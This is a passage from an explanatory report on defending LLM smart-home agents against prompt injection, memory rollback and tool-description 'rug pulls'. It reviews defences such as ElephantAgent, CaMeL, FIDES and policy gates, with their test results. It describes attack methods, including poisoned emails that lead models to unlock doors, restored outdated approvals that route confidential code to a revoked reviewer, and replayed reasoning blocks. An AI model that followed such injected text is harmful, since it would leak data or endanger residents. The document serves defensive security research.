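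Residents will sometimes want to edit a file by hand, and the guard can't distinguish such an edit from an attack. It accepts the edit only if the user approves it. Each approval covers one change from a specific old text to a specific new one, so an attacker can't reuse it later to restore the old text.

### The revoked reviewer

Jin and colleagues tested the protocol on DeepSeek Harness, open-source software for running agents. In their rollback example, an organisation uses outside software to review code. The agent's memory file originally approves Reviewer-A, an outside vendor's service. A later version revokes that approval for confidential code and allows only Reviewer-B, an internal service. Both services offer the same tool with the same description, so the agent can choose between them only by using the memory file.

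The attacker stops the agent, restores the old state and lets it restart. A user then asks the agent to send confidential code to the currently authorised reviewer. The attack succeeds if the agent sends the code to Reviewer-A. None of the restored text is malicious, and the organisation itself wrote the approval.

In the other main test, an outside service changes its tool description after the user has approved it, which security researchers call a rug pull. The new description includes an instruction for the agent to copy internal notes into its request.

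The researchers ran each attack ten times on the original software, on five existing defences and on the version with ElephantAgent. All of them used the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The last two columns count the trials in which the attacker received the confidential text:

| System | What it checks or does | Changed tool description | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original software | No added defence | 5 | 10 |
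| MemLineage | Signatures on memory entries, and what each entry came from | 10 | 10 |
| A-MemGuard | Agreement between conclusions drawn from memory | 10 | 7 |
| Tool pinning | Hashes of approved tool descriptions | 0 | 10 |
| ACE | Flow of data through a plan made from trusted input | 0 | 10 |
| Tool Result Parsing | Keeps only the necessary data from tool results | 8 | 10 |
| With ElephantAgent | Match between the current state and the latest ledger entry | 0 | 0 |

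The model itself blocked half of the changed tool descriptions on the original software but none of the rollbacks. MemLineage failed under rollback because every restored entry still had a valid signature. Tool pinning failed because the attacker restored its stored hashes along with the old memory. In three trials, A-MemGuard happened to classify the old policy as unsafe and gave the agent no memory.

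The five defences were designed for other attacks, so this was a hard test for them. Tool pinning, for example, protects tool descriptions and isn't meant to protect memory. The researchers also had to use someone else's version of MemLineage because its designers hadn't released their code. The table is therefore better evidence of a gap in what the defences check than of how they rank.

ElephantAgent's check compares two digests and doesn't judge what the text means. Jin and colleagues prove that it rejects altered and outdated states if their assumptions hold. The ten trials mainly test whether the software applies the check everywhere it should. They would be weak evidence for a filter that judges meaning, because a filter that failed a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of passing all ten (0.75^10).

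That proved difficult because DeepSeek Harness automatically reloaded the instruction file whenever the agent's tools touched the working folder, which would have let in unchecked text. There was also a short gap between inspecting a request and sending it. In four tests, a change made during that gap got through every time until the researchers added a final check. A developer adapting the protocol to a home hub would have to find all the similar paths in the hub's software.

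The researchers then attacked the protocol itself in 14 ways, with ten trials each, and all 140 attempts failed. They edited memory files, impersonated the ledger, replayed its messages and crashed the guard during updates.

### Cost and assumptions

With ElephantAgent, the agent completed all 50 coding trials and took 2% to 7% longer than with the original software, after the researchers removed random variation in the model's speed. The protocol added 0.6 to 1.0 seconds to tasks that took about 8 to 54 seconds. Contacting the ledger caused very little of this delay, but the ledger was in the same data centre as the agent. Contacting it from a hub over a home internet connection would take longer.

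The delay also grows with the size of the state, because this version rehashes the entire state for each request. In a separate test with a simulated model, a step took 45 milliseconds with 733 kilobytes of state and 97 milliseconds with 2,911 kilobytes, compared with about 22 milliseconds without the protocol. Jin and colleagues suggest hashing only what has changed.

Storage may be a bigger problem for a small device. The test version saved a full copy of the state after every request. At 500 kilobytes a copy and 50 requests a day, a hub would fill about 9 gigabytes a year. Saving copies less often would use less space but leave fewer points to return to after an attack.

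The guarantee also depends on several assumptions:

- **Hardware.** The guard and the ledger must run in TEEs that work as their makers claim. The tests used server processors, which home hubs don't have.
- **Approvals.** The user approves the first set of tools and notes, and every later edit made by hand. If a tool description is malicious from the start and the user approves it, the ledger will protect the malicious version.
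- **The ledger's availability.** If the guard can't reach the ledger, it refuses to continue. Someone who blocks the home's internet connection can therefore stop the agent, though not make it use old notes.
- **The connection to the model.** Jin and colleagues assume that it is secure, so the protocol doesn't protect against a router that changes the model's reply.

An attacker can also delete the encrypted records on the device. The agent then stops, and the user has to approve the local files before it can start again. In principle, an attacker could restore the March notes, delete the records and hope that a resident approves the notes without noticing they are old.

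C is also narrower than the context c = (p, d, k, h) in the earlier notation, where h meant the history and not a digest. C covers only the instructions and tool descriptions (k) and the stored history (h). It leaves out the user's new request and fresh outside data because these change constantly and have no approved version to compare with. The state will therefore still match the ledger if someone falsifies the door sensor's reading.

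The researchers tested a similar case in which the agent used a saved copy of a security notice. The copy was in an ordinary working file outside C, and the attacker rewrote it between two requests. The ledger check passed in all ten trials, and the attacker's text entered the agent's memory as a normal tool result.

### Returning to a clean state

The ledger records injected text the same way it records anything else that arrives during normal use, such as the courier's email that became a household note. It also records when the text entered the state, so the system can return to an earlier state.

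Jin and colleagues tested this with an online security notice that asked the agent to include its current work in its next request. As expected, ElephantAgent accepted the text and recorded it. The recovery then worked as follows:

1. The user exports the history, and the guard checks every record against the ledger's signed receipts.
2. An auditor looks for the first record that contains unwanted content. In the test, this was another language model, GPT-6 Astra.
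3. The guard restores the latest saved state from before that record.
4. It closes the old ledger with a final entry that no real state can match, so the attacker can't bring the poisoned state back. It then starts a new ledger with the restored state.

The auditor found the right record in all ten poisoned sessions and raised no alarm in ten clean ones. Every recovery succeeded, and the recovery command took a median of 1.8 seconds.

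These sessions had only five records each, and the auditor looked for instructions that didn't belong. A household's history might cover thousands of requests, and a sentence about an unlocked side door contains no instruction. The auditor also has to read the malicious text, so an attacker might try to mislead it too. The test gives no success rate for either problem.

Restoring a clean state also removes every genuine change made after it. If the false note arrived in April and someone discovers it in July, the residents lose three months of notes unless they add them again. Recovery affects only the agent's state, so it can't retrieve an email the agent has already sent. Jin and colleagues recommend regular audits, because finding the poison sooner limits the loss.

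### What a TEE adds to a device

ElephantAgent needs a TEE because otherwise an attacker who controls the operating system could switch off the guard. The other party also needs evidence that the guard is running, which remote attestation provides. The hardware computes a digest of the software as it starts and signs the digest. The other party then checks the signature and compares the digest with the one it expects.

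Many phones already have a TEE, such as Arm's TrustZone, but manufacturers mostly use these for small tasks like face recognition. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture. The architecture lets a device create several protected virtual machines, called realms, whose memory the operating system can't read or change. The main software that manages the realms has about 27,000 lines of code. The hypervisor, with about 300,000 lines, still divides up the device's memory and processing time, but nobody has to trust it with the contents of a realm.

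AgenTEE puts the agent's software, the language model and each outside application in separate realms. Each company loads a public program into its realm and uses attestation to check that the right program is running. It sends its private material, such as model weights or standing instructions, only after this check succeeds. The realms check one another in the same way before exchanging data through protected memory.

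AgenTEE runs the model on the device, unlike the hub in this example. With a cloud model, the realms could still protect the agent's software and its memory while in use, but not anything at the provider or at a router on the way.

Abdollahi and colleagues compared AgenTEE with ordinary programs running on the same board. AgenTEE added less than 5.15% to the total time for a request, and up to 6.57% to the model's part of the work. They tested two small models and two simple agents, a chatbot and a travel planner.

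No commercial device has this Arm technology yet, so the researchers imitated it on a Radxa Rock 5B, a small, inexpensive computer. The percentages are therefore estimates for future hardware. The test system was far too slow for a home assistant. Typical answers took between 98 seconds and about eight minutes, mostly because the board was slow and the model ran without a graphics chip or similar accelerator.

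A TEE alone can't prove that stored data is current. It can encrypt its memory before a shutdown so that nobody can read or edit the saved file, but an attacker can still replace the file with an older one the same TEE encrypted. Jin and colleagues included this case in their threat model, so they keep the ledger on other machines.

### A genuine device can forward a malicious message

Attestation covers the software that started on the device, not the text that the software later reads. Suppose a provider asked every hub for an attestation before accepting its requests. The courier's false email would still get through:

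1. The hub starts the approved software, and the hardware signs the digest.
2. The email arrives through the resident's usual mail service.
3. The hub copies the text into the prompt without changing a character and sends it over an encrypted connection.
4. The provider checks the attestation and finds exactly the software it expected.
5. The model reads that the side door stays unlocked on Tuesdays and requests the unlock.

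No check has failed here. The software is genuine and the hub has delivered the email accurately, but the email is false.

Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) uses attestation to decide whether to trust a device's hardware and running software. It uses provenance to decide whether to trust what that software loads, such as model weights, tool descriptions and searchable documents. Microsoft requires both because approved software can load a poisoned file, and a clean file can end up on a compromised device.

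Even both together don't make the text safe. As Microsoft points out, a signature can prove where a document came from but not that a model can safely interpret it. An attacker who works for the courier or has broken into its server could have sent the courier's email with a valid signature.

Attestation similarly cannot show that a sensor's reading is true. If someone holds a magnet against a door sensor so that it reports "closed", an attested hub will pass on the false reading unchanged.

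The evidence also goes out of date, because a device can change after it has proved its state. Microsoft therefore recommends treating access to keys and data as a lease that the device has to renew with new evidence. For a hub, the key for the front door would stop working if the hub could no longer prove that it is running approved software.

### Transcripts that others can verify

The hub's owner might also need to prove later what the assistant and the user said to each other. In *VCT*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) designed a system for this, mainly for courts and auditors. They note that screenshots are easy to forge and that a provider controls how it stores and displays a conversation.

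Their system treats each question and its answer as one unit and links the units in a chain. In simplified form, the digest of unit i is

xᵢ = H(qᵢ, aᵢ, mᵢ, xᵢ₋₁)

where q is the question, a is the answer, m holds details such as the time, and xᵢ₋₁ is the digest of the previous unit. Changing an old answer changes its digest and every later one in the chain.

A conversation can also branch, for instance when a user asks for a new answer to an old question. The system gives each branch its own chain. It combines the last digests of all the branches into one digest for the conversation, then combines the conversation digests into one for the account. Both steps use a Merkle tree, which repeatedly hashes digests in pairs until one is left. To prove that one conversation out of 1,000 belongs to the account, a person needs only about ten other digests, not the other 999 conversations.

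The user and the provider both sign the account's digest. A dishonest provider could still show one history to the user's phone and another to the hub. To catch this, the devices exchange the signed digests directly. If two digests conflict, the user has evidence that the provider can't easily deny, because it signed both.

Signatures and digests added only 0.9% to the storage for 21 kilobytes of text, and the main operations took at most a few milliseconds in a prototype. But the provider must sign every update, so a hub's maker can't add the system alone.

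ElephantAgent and VCT use similar mathematics, but ElephantAgent stops a request if the stored state is old, while VCT helps someone check a record afterwards. Neither proves that the record means what it appears to mean. For example, after the Android notification attack described earlier, a verified transcript would only confirm that the user's "yes" was genuine.

### What providers sign

The large providers already protect one part of the context that devices send back: the model's own reasoning, as in the signed Claude blocks mentioned earlier. They encrypt it, and the client returns it so that the model can continue from where it stopped. Their documentation describes these arrangements:

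| Provider | What the client sends back | Check or purpose described |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Encrypted reasoning | The API checks that Claude produced it and, on newer models, that the earlier context is unchanged |
| Google | Encrypted "thought signatures" | Gemini 3 returns an error if they are missing when the model calls functions |
| OpenAI | Encrypted reasoning and compacted history | Conversations can continue when OpenAI doesn't store them |

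Anthropic's *Thinking* page tells developers to return these blocks unchanged, and Google's Gemini API documentation gives the same instruction for thought signatures. OpenAI's *websocket events* page says that encrypted reasoning allows longer conversations with customers who don't want OpenAI to keep their data. OpenAI uses a similar encrypted field when it shortens a long history.

In 2026, a cryptographer's experiments showed that such blocks could be authentic without being current. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rejected altered blocks but accepted old, unaltered ones in the wrong conversation and even from a different account. The signature on the March notes has the same weakness, because it proves who approved them but not when they stopped applying.

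Anthropic has since added a check that the standing instructions, tools and earlier messages are the same as when Claude produced the block, according to its help-centre article *Preserved thinking*. If they aren't, the API returns an error, or drops the reasoning if the developer has chosen that option. The check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

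The company introduced the check to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's output without permission. By editing the text before a block, a user could get Claude to reveal its hidden reasoning. Protection against altered history is a side effect, and it has large gaps:

- An attacker who can edit the history can often delete the reasoning blocks as well. Outside a series of tool calls, Anthropic lets clients leave out earlier ones.
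- A hub that starts a new conversation each evening sends no old blocks, so there is nothing to compare its notes with.
- If an attacker restores a complete older copy of a conversation, each block will still match the messages before it. Nothing in the documented check would show that a newer copy exists.

Reasoning blocks from Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 also work only in the account that produced them or one linked to it. The API silently drops them anywhere else. On those models, this prevents an attacker from planting reasoning from their own account in a victim's history, but it does not prevent them from reusing the victim's own reasoning.

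The blocks also make injected text harder to remove. A developer who deletes the courier's email from the history may leave behind reasoning that Claude based on it, and can't check because the reasoning is encrypted. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* page advises developers to delete every reasoning block after the point where the injected text first appeared. Any false household note that Claude saved in the meantime is stored on the hub, so the developer has to find and delete it separately.

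## How can the device stop a misled model from acting?

The filters and checks described so far let some malicious context through, so a designer should assume that the model will sometimes accept false context as true. *Airlock* (2026) supports this assumption with a test in a physical smart-home setup, where a group of AI agents prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar. The researchers corrupted one booking and tried six models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4. In every run with a corrupted booking, the model that read it accepted it. A booking is ordinary data, so there was little to mark the corrupted one as false.

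### What a policy gate checks

A policy gate treats every tool call from the model as a proposal, which it can refuse before the equipment receives anything. Suppose the courier's false note leads the model to request unlocking the side door when a resident mentions a parcel. Before running the call, the gate could check four things:

1. The hub accepts unlock commands from the model at all.
2. The call names a lock that exists in this home, spelled exactly, and contains nothing extra.
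3. A resident asked the hub to unlock this door in the current request.
4. Someone is at home, according to a recent sensor reading, and the house isn't in holiday mode.

The call fails the third check because the resident only mentioned a parcel. The gate doesn't have to detect that the email is an attack or verify the note.

The third check is the hardest to write, since residents don't speak in fixed commands. The hub could look for the door's name and a word such as "unlock" in the transcript of the request, or require a button press. It shouldn't leave the check to a model whose input includes the note, because the note may already have misled that model.

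### Why the rule has to be in code

A developer could instead write the rule into the model's instructions. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches for a front door lock. It comes from the group whose MQTT broker accepted forged messages in the earlier study. In the new system, one agent asks another to unlock the door and may add a false claim, for example that it has confirmed a resident is home.

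Their policy has seven conditions. Four concern a permission record called a lease. The coordinating agent must have issued the lease to this sender, for this action and for the current version of the home's stored state. Two more require a presence reading from a phone, camera or button that is less than 30 seconds old. The last forbids unlocking in vacation or lockdown mode. The gate doesn't process the free text of the message, so a persuasive claim can't change the result. The gate also blocks the action if a value is missing or has the wrong type, or if the action has no policy.

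The researchers tested four open models, two of them both with and without extended reasoning. These are the averages:

| What applies the rule | Unauthorised unlocks that went ahead | Valid requests that failed |
|---|---|---|
| The model, with no rule | 87% | 0.8% |
| The model, told to confirm that a resident is home | 91% | 3.6% |
| The model, given all seven conditions in prose | 25% | 17% |
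| A separate model that only checks requests | 18% | 8.6% |
| The policy gate | 0% | 0% |

The models were bad at exact comparisons. When given the full policy in prose, they accepted 69% of values that differed from a valid one only in capitalisation, and 14% of clearly different values. In 177 of the 183 wrongful unlocks under that policy, the model had already looked up the information that should have stopped it.

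In another test, with five policies for doors, a siren and a camera, the gate refused all 682 invalid requests and accepted all 150 valid ones, taking about a millisecond each time. But the researchers generated the invalid requests from the same conditions that the gate enforces, so the result shows that the code applies its rules exactly, not that the rules are sufficient. When the researchers removed the two conditions about presence, the gate accepted all 24 requests that only those conditions would have stopped. The requests also went to a test inbox, so the test didn't operate any physical locks.

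Models did better at writing rules than at applying them. When Zhan and colleagues gave the same models the rules in prose, the models wrote correct policies in 28 of 30 attempts and fixed the other two after one error message. A program checked each policy before any request arrived. Xu and colleagues got a much worse result with Progent, as described earlier, but there the model had to work out the policy itself during each task.

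When the researchers asked for looser policies for the sake of convenience, the models complied all 12 times. The researchers' software therefore accepts an automatic change only if it makes the policy stricter, and the owner must approve any other change.

### Three checks on the same false note

A hub's maker might use a list of permitted actions (an allowlist), a label recording where the note came from, or a question to the resident. For the false note about the side door, they compare as follows:

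| Check | What happens to the unlock call | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of actions | It runs if the list includes unlocking the side door | Taking it off the list also stops residents from unlocking the door by voice |
| Source label | The gate blocks it, because the note came from an email | The hub may have dropped the label when it saved the note |
| Confirmation of the exact action | The hub asks, "Unlock the side door now?" | A resident who is expecting a parcel may say yes |

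The gate's own code should write the approval question from the tool call. If the model writes it, an attacker may be able to influence the wording, as in the misleading-consent attack on Gemini. The question could also name the source: "A note saved from an email led to this request." Each approval should cover only one action and expire soon.

A harmful action can still pass all three checks. Suppose a poisoned note gives the overnight boiler temperature as 8°C. On a January night, a resident asks the hub to get the house ready, and the model requests 8°C. The allowlist includes the boiler, and 8°C is a setting the residents use when they are away. The boiler's rule accepts saved notes because the residents keep their preferences there. The hub doesn't ask for confirmation because the temperature changes every day. By morning the house could be dangerously cold for a baby or an elderly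 resident.

A gate also can't check a call that the model never makes. If the model relies on a false note that the cleaner is coming late, it may leave the door unlocked. The gate's evidence can also be false. For example, someone who relays the signal from a resident's phone can make the hub record that the resident is at home.

### Labels that follow the data

A source label is useful only if it survives when the hub copies, summarises and saves the text. Information-flow control attaches a security label to each piece of data and passes the label on to everything the system derives from that data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, Microsoft's version for AI agents.

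FIDES gives data an integrity label, either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). When the system combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both were:

T ⊔ T = T, but T ⊔ U = U

where ⊔ means "combined with". A summary of nine residents' notes and one courier's email is therefore untrusted. Under the strictest policy, an important tool call f with arguments a₁ to aₙ may run only if

ℓ(f) ⊔ ℓ(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(aₙ) = T

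Here ℓ(f) is the label of everything the model had read when it chose the call, and ℓ(a₁) is the label of the first argument.

A second label lists who may read the data. If Ana and Ben may read the calendar, and Ben and Cara may read the door log, only Ben may read a summary of both. The gate can refuse to send the summary to anyone else. This rule limits what an injection can leak, but doesn't prevent the injection itself.

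The integrity rule, if applied simply, would make a hub almost useless after it read one email, because everything the model did next would count as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable and showing the planning model only the variable's name. If the plan depends on something in the text, a separate model without tools can read it and return a yes or no. A policy may accept this answer because a yes or no can't carry a new instruction, though the answer may still be false.

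The researchers tested this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The attacks succeeded 152 times against a basic agent without checks, and never when the software enforced the policies. The checks reduced the share of tasks that the agents completed when there was no attack:

| Type of task | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
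| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack messages | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Hiding text in variables recovered much of the loss, except in travel, where the policies allowed many tools to use untrusted data anyway. GPT-4o often used the variables badly. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

The security result depends on good labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a hub's maker has no such list of attacks to work from. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that developers also lack principled rules for deciding when it is safe to relax a label.

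### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), decides what the agent may do before it reads any untrusted text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain the design. Suppose a resident says, "Check my mail, and if a delivery is due tonight, turn on the porch light":

1. A planning model sees only this request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short program that fetches the mail, asks whether a delivery is due and, if so, turns on the light.
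2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It stores the mail in a variable that the planning model never sees.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the mail and answers the question.
4. The interpreter labels the answer with its source, and the label follows any value that the program computes from it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels of the arguments against a policy.

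An email about the side door can't make the hub unlock it, because the program contains no unlock command. But a false email can still make the hub turn on the porch light. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this branch steering. The attacker can't add a step but can influence which of the planned steps the program takes. If the resident had asked the hub to unlock the door when a delivery was due, the same false email would unlock the door.

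In its first tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL was much more secure than defences that mark untrusted text or remove unneeded tools. It reduced the number of tasks completed, but Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the reduction as comparatively modest. Later tests have found larger reductions, and a weakness in systems with several agents.

Peters-Gill and colleagues divided the AgentDojo tasks among agents that delegate work to one another. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it. In every attack that still succeeded, one agent had copied untrusted text into its instructions to another, which treated the text as its user's words. Sending instructions and data through separate channels reduced the rate to zero.

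The 12.9% came mostly from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the attacks were not adaptive, so this is weak evidence that it needs no protection.

On a second benchmark, which covers industrial equipment maintenance, CaMeL reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Many of the failures occurred because a result revealed the need for another step that the program did not include.

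Agents that operate a computer screen need far more complex plans. Foerster and colleagues found that the agents' programs had about 40 branches, compared with four on AgentDojo. With CaMeL, the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. The researchers also attacked the agents with advertisements that imitated cookie notices. The plan already included dismissing such notices, so clicking the attacker's link was permitted.

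### Checking values instead of fixing the whole plan

Two designs from 2026 don't ask the model to write a program. CapLite, by Xu and colleagues, derives fixed rules from the tool descriptions. The model lists its proposed changes before it reads any results, and code rejects any change whose recipient, amount, object or destination isn't in the request itself.

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more flexible defense. A model given only the request and other trusted information specifies where each sensitive value may come from. For instance, if the user asks the agent to reply to Lily, her address may come from an email whose sender the mail system has authenticated. The agent can then change its plan freely, but code checks each sensitive value before a tool changes anything.

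| Defence | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Tasks completed without a defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, 15 open models | 0.14% | 27.2% | 50.2% |
| CapLite | AgentDojo, 15 open models | 0% | 29.0% | 50.2% |
| CaMeL | AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | Not given | 0% | 46.7% |
| ROPE | AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 0.3% | 36.7% | 46.7% |

The AgentDojo completion rates were measured under attack and the AgentDyn rates without one, so they aren't directly comparable. AgentDyn's tasks often require a change of plan partway through, which explains why CaMeL's completion rate there was zero. On AgentDojo, CaMeL had trouble because small models often couldn't write a working program. With one model, the program failed to run in 68% of cases.

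CapLite's rules would need changes to suit a home. They identify actions by verbs such as "send", "pay" and "set", and block any tool they can't classify. "Lock" and "unlock" aren't on the list, so a tool with either name would never run until the maker added the verb. If requests also had to name each object, the hub would have to ask before locking the doors in response to "Get the house ready for the night", which names no door.

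On one model, revising the attack text after each failure raised attackers' success rate against DRIFT, a defence that compares actions with an expected plan, from 7.1% to 28.5%, but made little difference against ROPE.

However, ROPE checks where a value came from, not whether the action makes sense, so an attacker may still be able to make the agent choose the wrong one of several accepted values. The user's own records can be trusted only if untrusted text never gets into them. Household notes that a model writes from emails fail this test, so the hub would have to treat them as outside content. By default, ROPE refuses irreversible actions unless the request identifies the target, which is a sensible rule for a door lock.

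### Giving the agent less power

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is allowed to do there. Android Developers' *Mitigate prompt injection attacks* recommends, for example, that an app give the model a tool that finds one contact by name instead of access to the whole contact list. A hub could similarly give its night routine a tool that can lock doors but not unlock them.

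*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a test home in which the researchers wrote each tool by hand, gave the agent a temporary token that the resident could revoke, and connected no critical devices. But they decided against Home Assistant's built-in interface for language models because it excluded administrative tasks. Their agent therefore had more power than the platform normally allows, which shows that wanting more features can easily conflict with least privilege.

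Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies the same idea to combinations of powers. Within one session, an agent that works without supervision should have at most two of these three properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

A hub that reads invitations, knows when the house is empty and controls the lock has all three properties. The maker could exclude outside content from any session that can use the lock. Alternatively, it could block the session that reads mail from accessing the locks, sensors or notes. If the hub needs all three properties at once, Meta recommends human approval or another reliable check.

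Stored notes can defeat this separation. If the hub saves a false note while reading mail and later loads it in a session that controls the lock, that session contains untrusted text even though it contains no email. Authenticating the memory doesn't help, because it shows only that the note hasn't changed since it was saved. The hub has to keep the note's source label or exclude notes that came from outside.

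### What can a device maker do without the provider?

The maker controls the software between the model and the equipment, so it can adopt most of these protections alone:

| Protection | Can the maker adopt it alone? | What it needs from the cloud service |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gate, narrow tools, confirmation | Yes | Nothing |
| Rule of Two | Yes, if the provider doesn't carry memory between sessions | A way to switch off shared memory |
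| CaMeL, FIDES, CapLite, ROPE | Yes, if the device runs every tool | Source labels for anything the provider's own tools fetch |
| Signed tool calls | No | A signature on each call |

CaMeL works with ordinary commercial models, and Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all their models through a public API. But when the provider searches the web or loads memories on its own servers, the hub can't label the resulting text because it never receives it. The hub could turn these features off or treat every reply that used them as untrusted.

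### Doors, boilers and valves

The gate has to check an action before it starts if its effects can't be undone. A resident can delete a bad calendar entry, but relocking a door doesn't remove a burglar who has already come in. Checking first is especially important because some equipment moves too quickly for a second command to stop it.

Refusing a command isn't always the safe choice, so each action needs its own default. Zhan and colleagues' gate refuses whenever a sensor reading is missing, which is sensible for unlocking a door from outside. But a person escaping a fire must be able to open the door from inside, so the handle has to work without the hub. A missing reading should probably not prevent a gas valve from closing either. Zhan and colleagues' rule that automatic changes may only make a policy stricter has the same limit, because an extra condition makes unlocking safer but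 could stop a valve from closing in an emergency.

The hub also needs a plan for when it loses its connection to the cloud. It could follow a local schedule that locks the doors at 11 pm and keeps the boiler at 17°C. It should discard cloud commands that arrive late, since conditions may have changed. If the schedule runs every night, it will also lock the doors when a misled model fails to send the command.

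A gate on the hub doesn't help if an attacker takes over the hub, a case that Zhan and colleagues exclude. The most important limits therefore belong in the equipment's firmware, where the hub can't change them. A lock could close again after 30 seconds, whatever commands it receives. A boiler could refuse any overnight setting below 15°C, including the 8°C in the earlier example, unless someone changes the limit on its control panel. Firmware limits would also apply to a false command that another program sends directly to the equipment.

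The experiments above give little direct evidence for these engineering recommendations. The lock tests ended before any lock moved, and the test home with hand-written tools had no critical devices.

### Do strict rules make the assistant useless?

People want an assistant that can work out what they mean, but a strict gate may refuse anything they didn't spell out. The task losses above show that this is a serious objection, even for the strongest models.

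Open-ended requests are the easiest to attack. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no defence, on banking tasks. Attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the request specified everything, 23.2% when it left a value open and 66.7% when it left the choice of action open. An agent told to "do what this email asks" takes its action from the email, so the email's author can choose that action.

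A home hub may be able to avoid much of the loss of usefulness, because few of its actions are dangerous. It could let the model control lights and music freely, set the boiler within a narrow range and lock any door. Unlocking a door and a few similar actions would need an explicit request from the user. "Get the house ready for the night" would then work without further confirmation. None of these studies measured how many ordinary household requests such a gate would block, so the benefit is plausible but unproven.

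Relying on the model's judgement can also block valid requests. When Zhan and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B the policy in prose, it completed only 17 of 60 valid unlock requests. It often output that every check had passed, then stopped without opening the door.

Asking the user to confirm actions preserves more flexibility but works only if people read the question. Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, and Meta warns that users may approve warnings blindly. Neither reports how often this happens. In the router study described earlier, most of the Codex sessions that passed through the decoys were running without asking the user for approval, though people who use such relays may be less careful than most.

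Confirmation probably works much better when the hub rarely asks for it. A hub that asks a resident to confirm 20 actions a day will ask 7,300 questions a year, and a resident who has approved thousands of harmless ones is unlikely to notice the one an attacker caused. In the CapLite tests, the need for confirmation was the main cause of failure in 84 of 1,455 ordinary tasks, or about 6%. At that rate, a hub that handles 20 requests a day would ask about one question a day. A resident might still read a daily question, but this was not tested because the tests had no human users.
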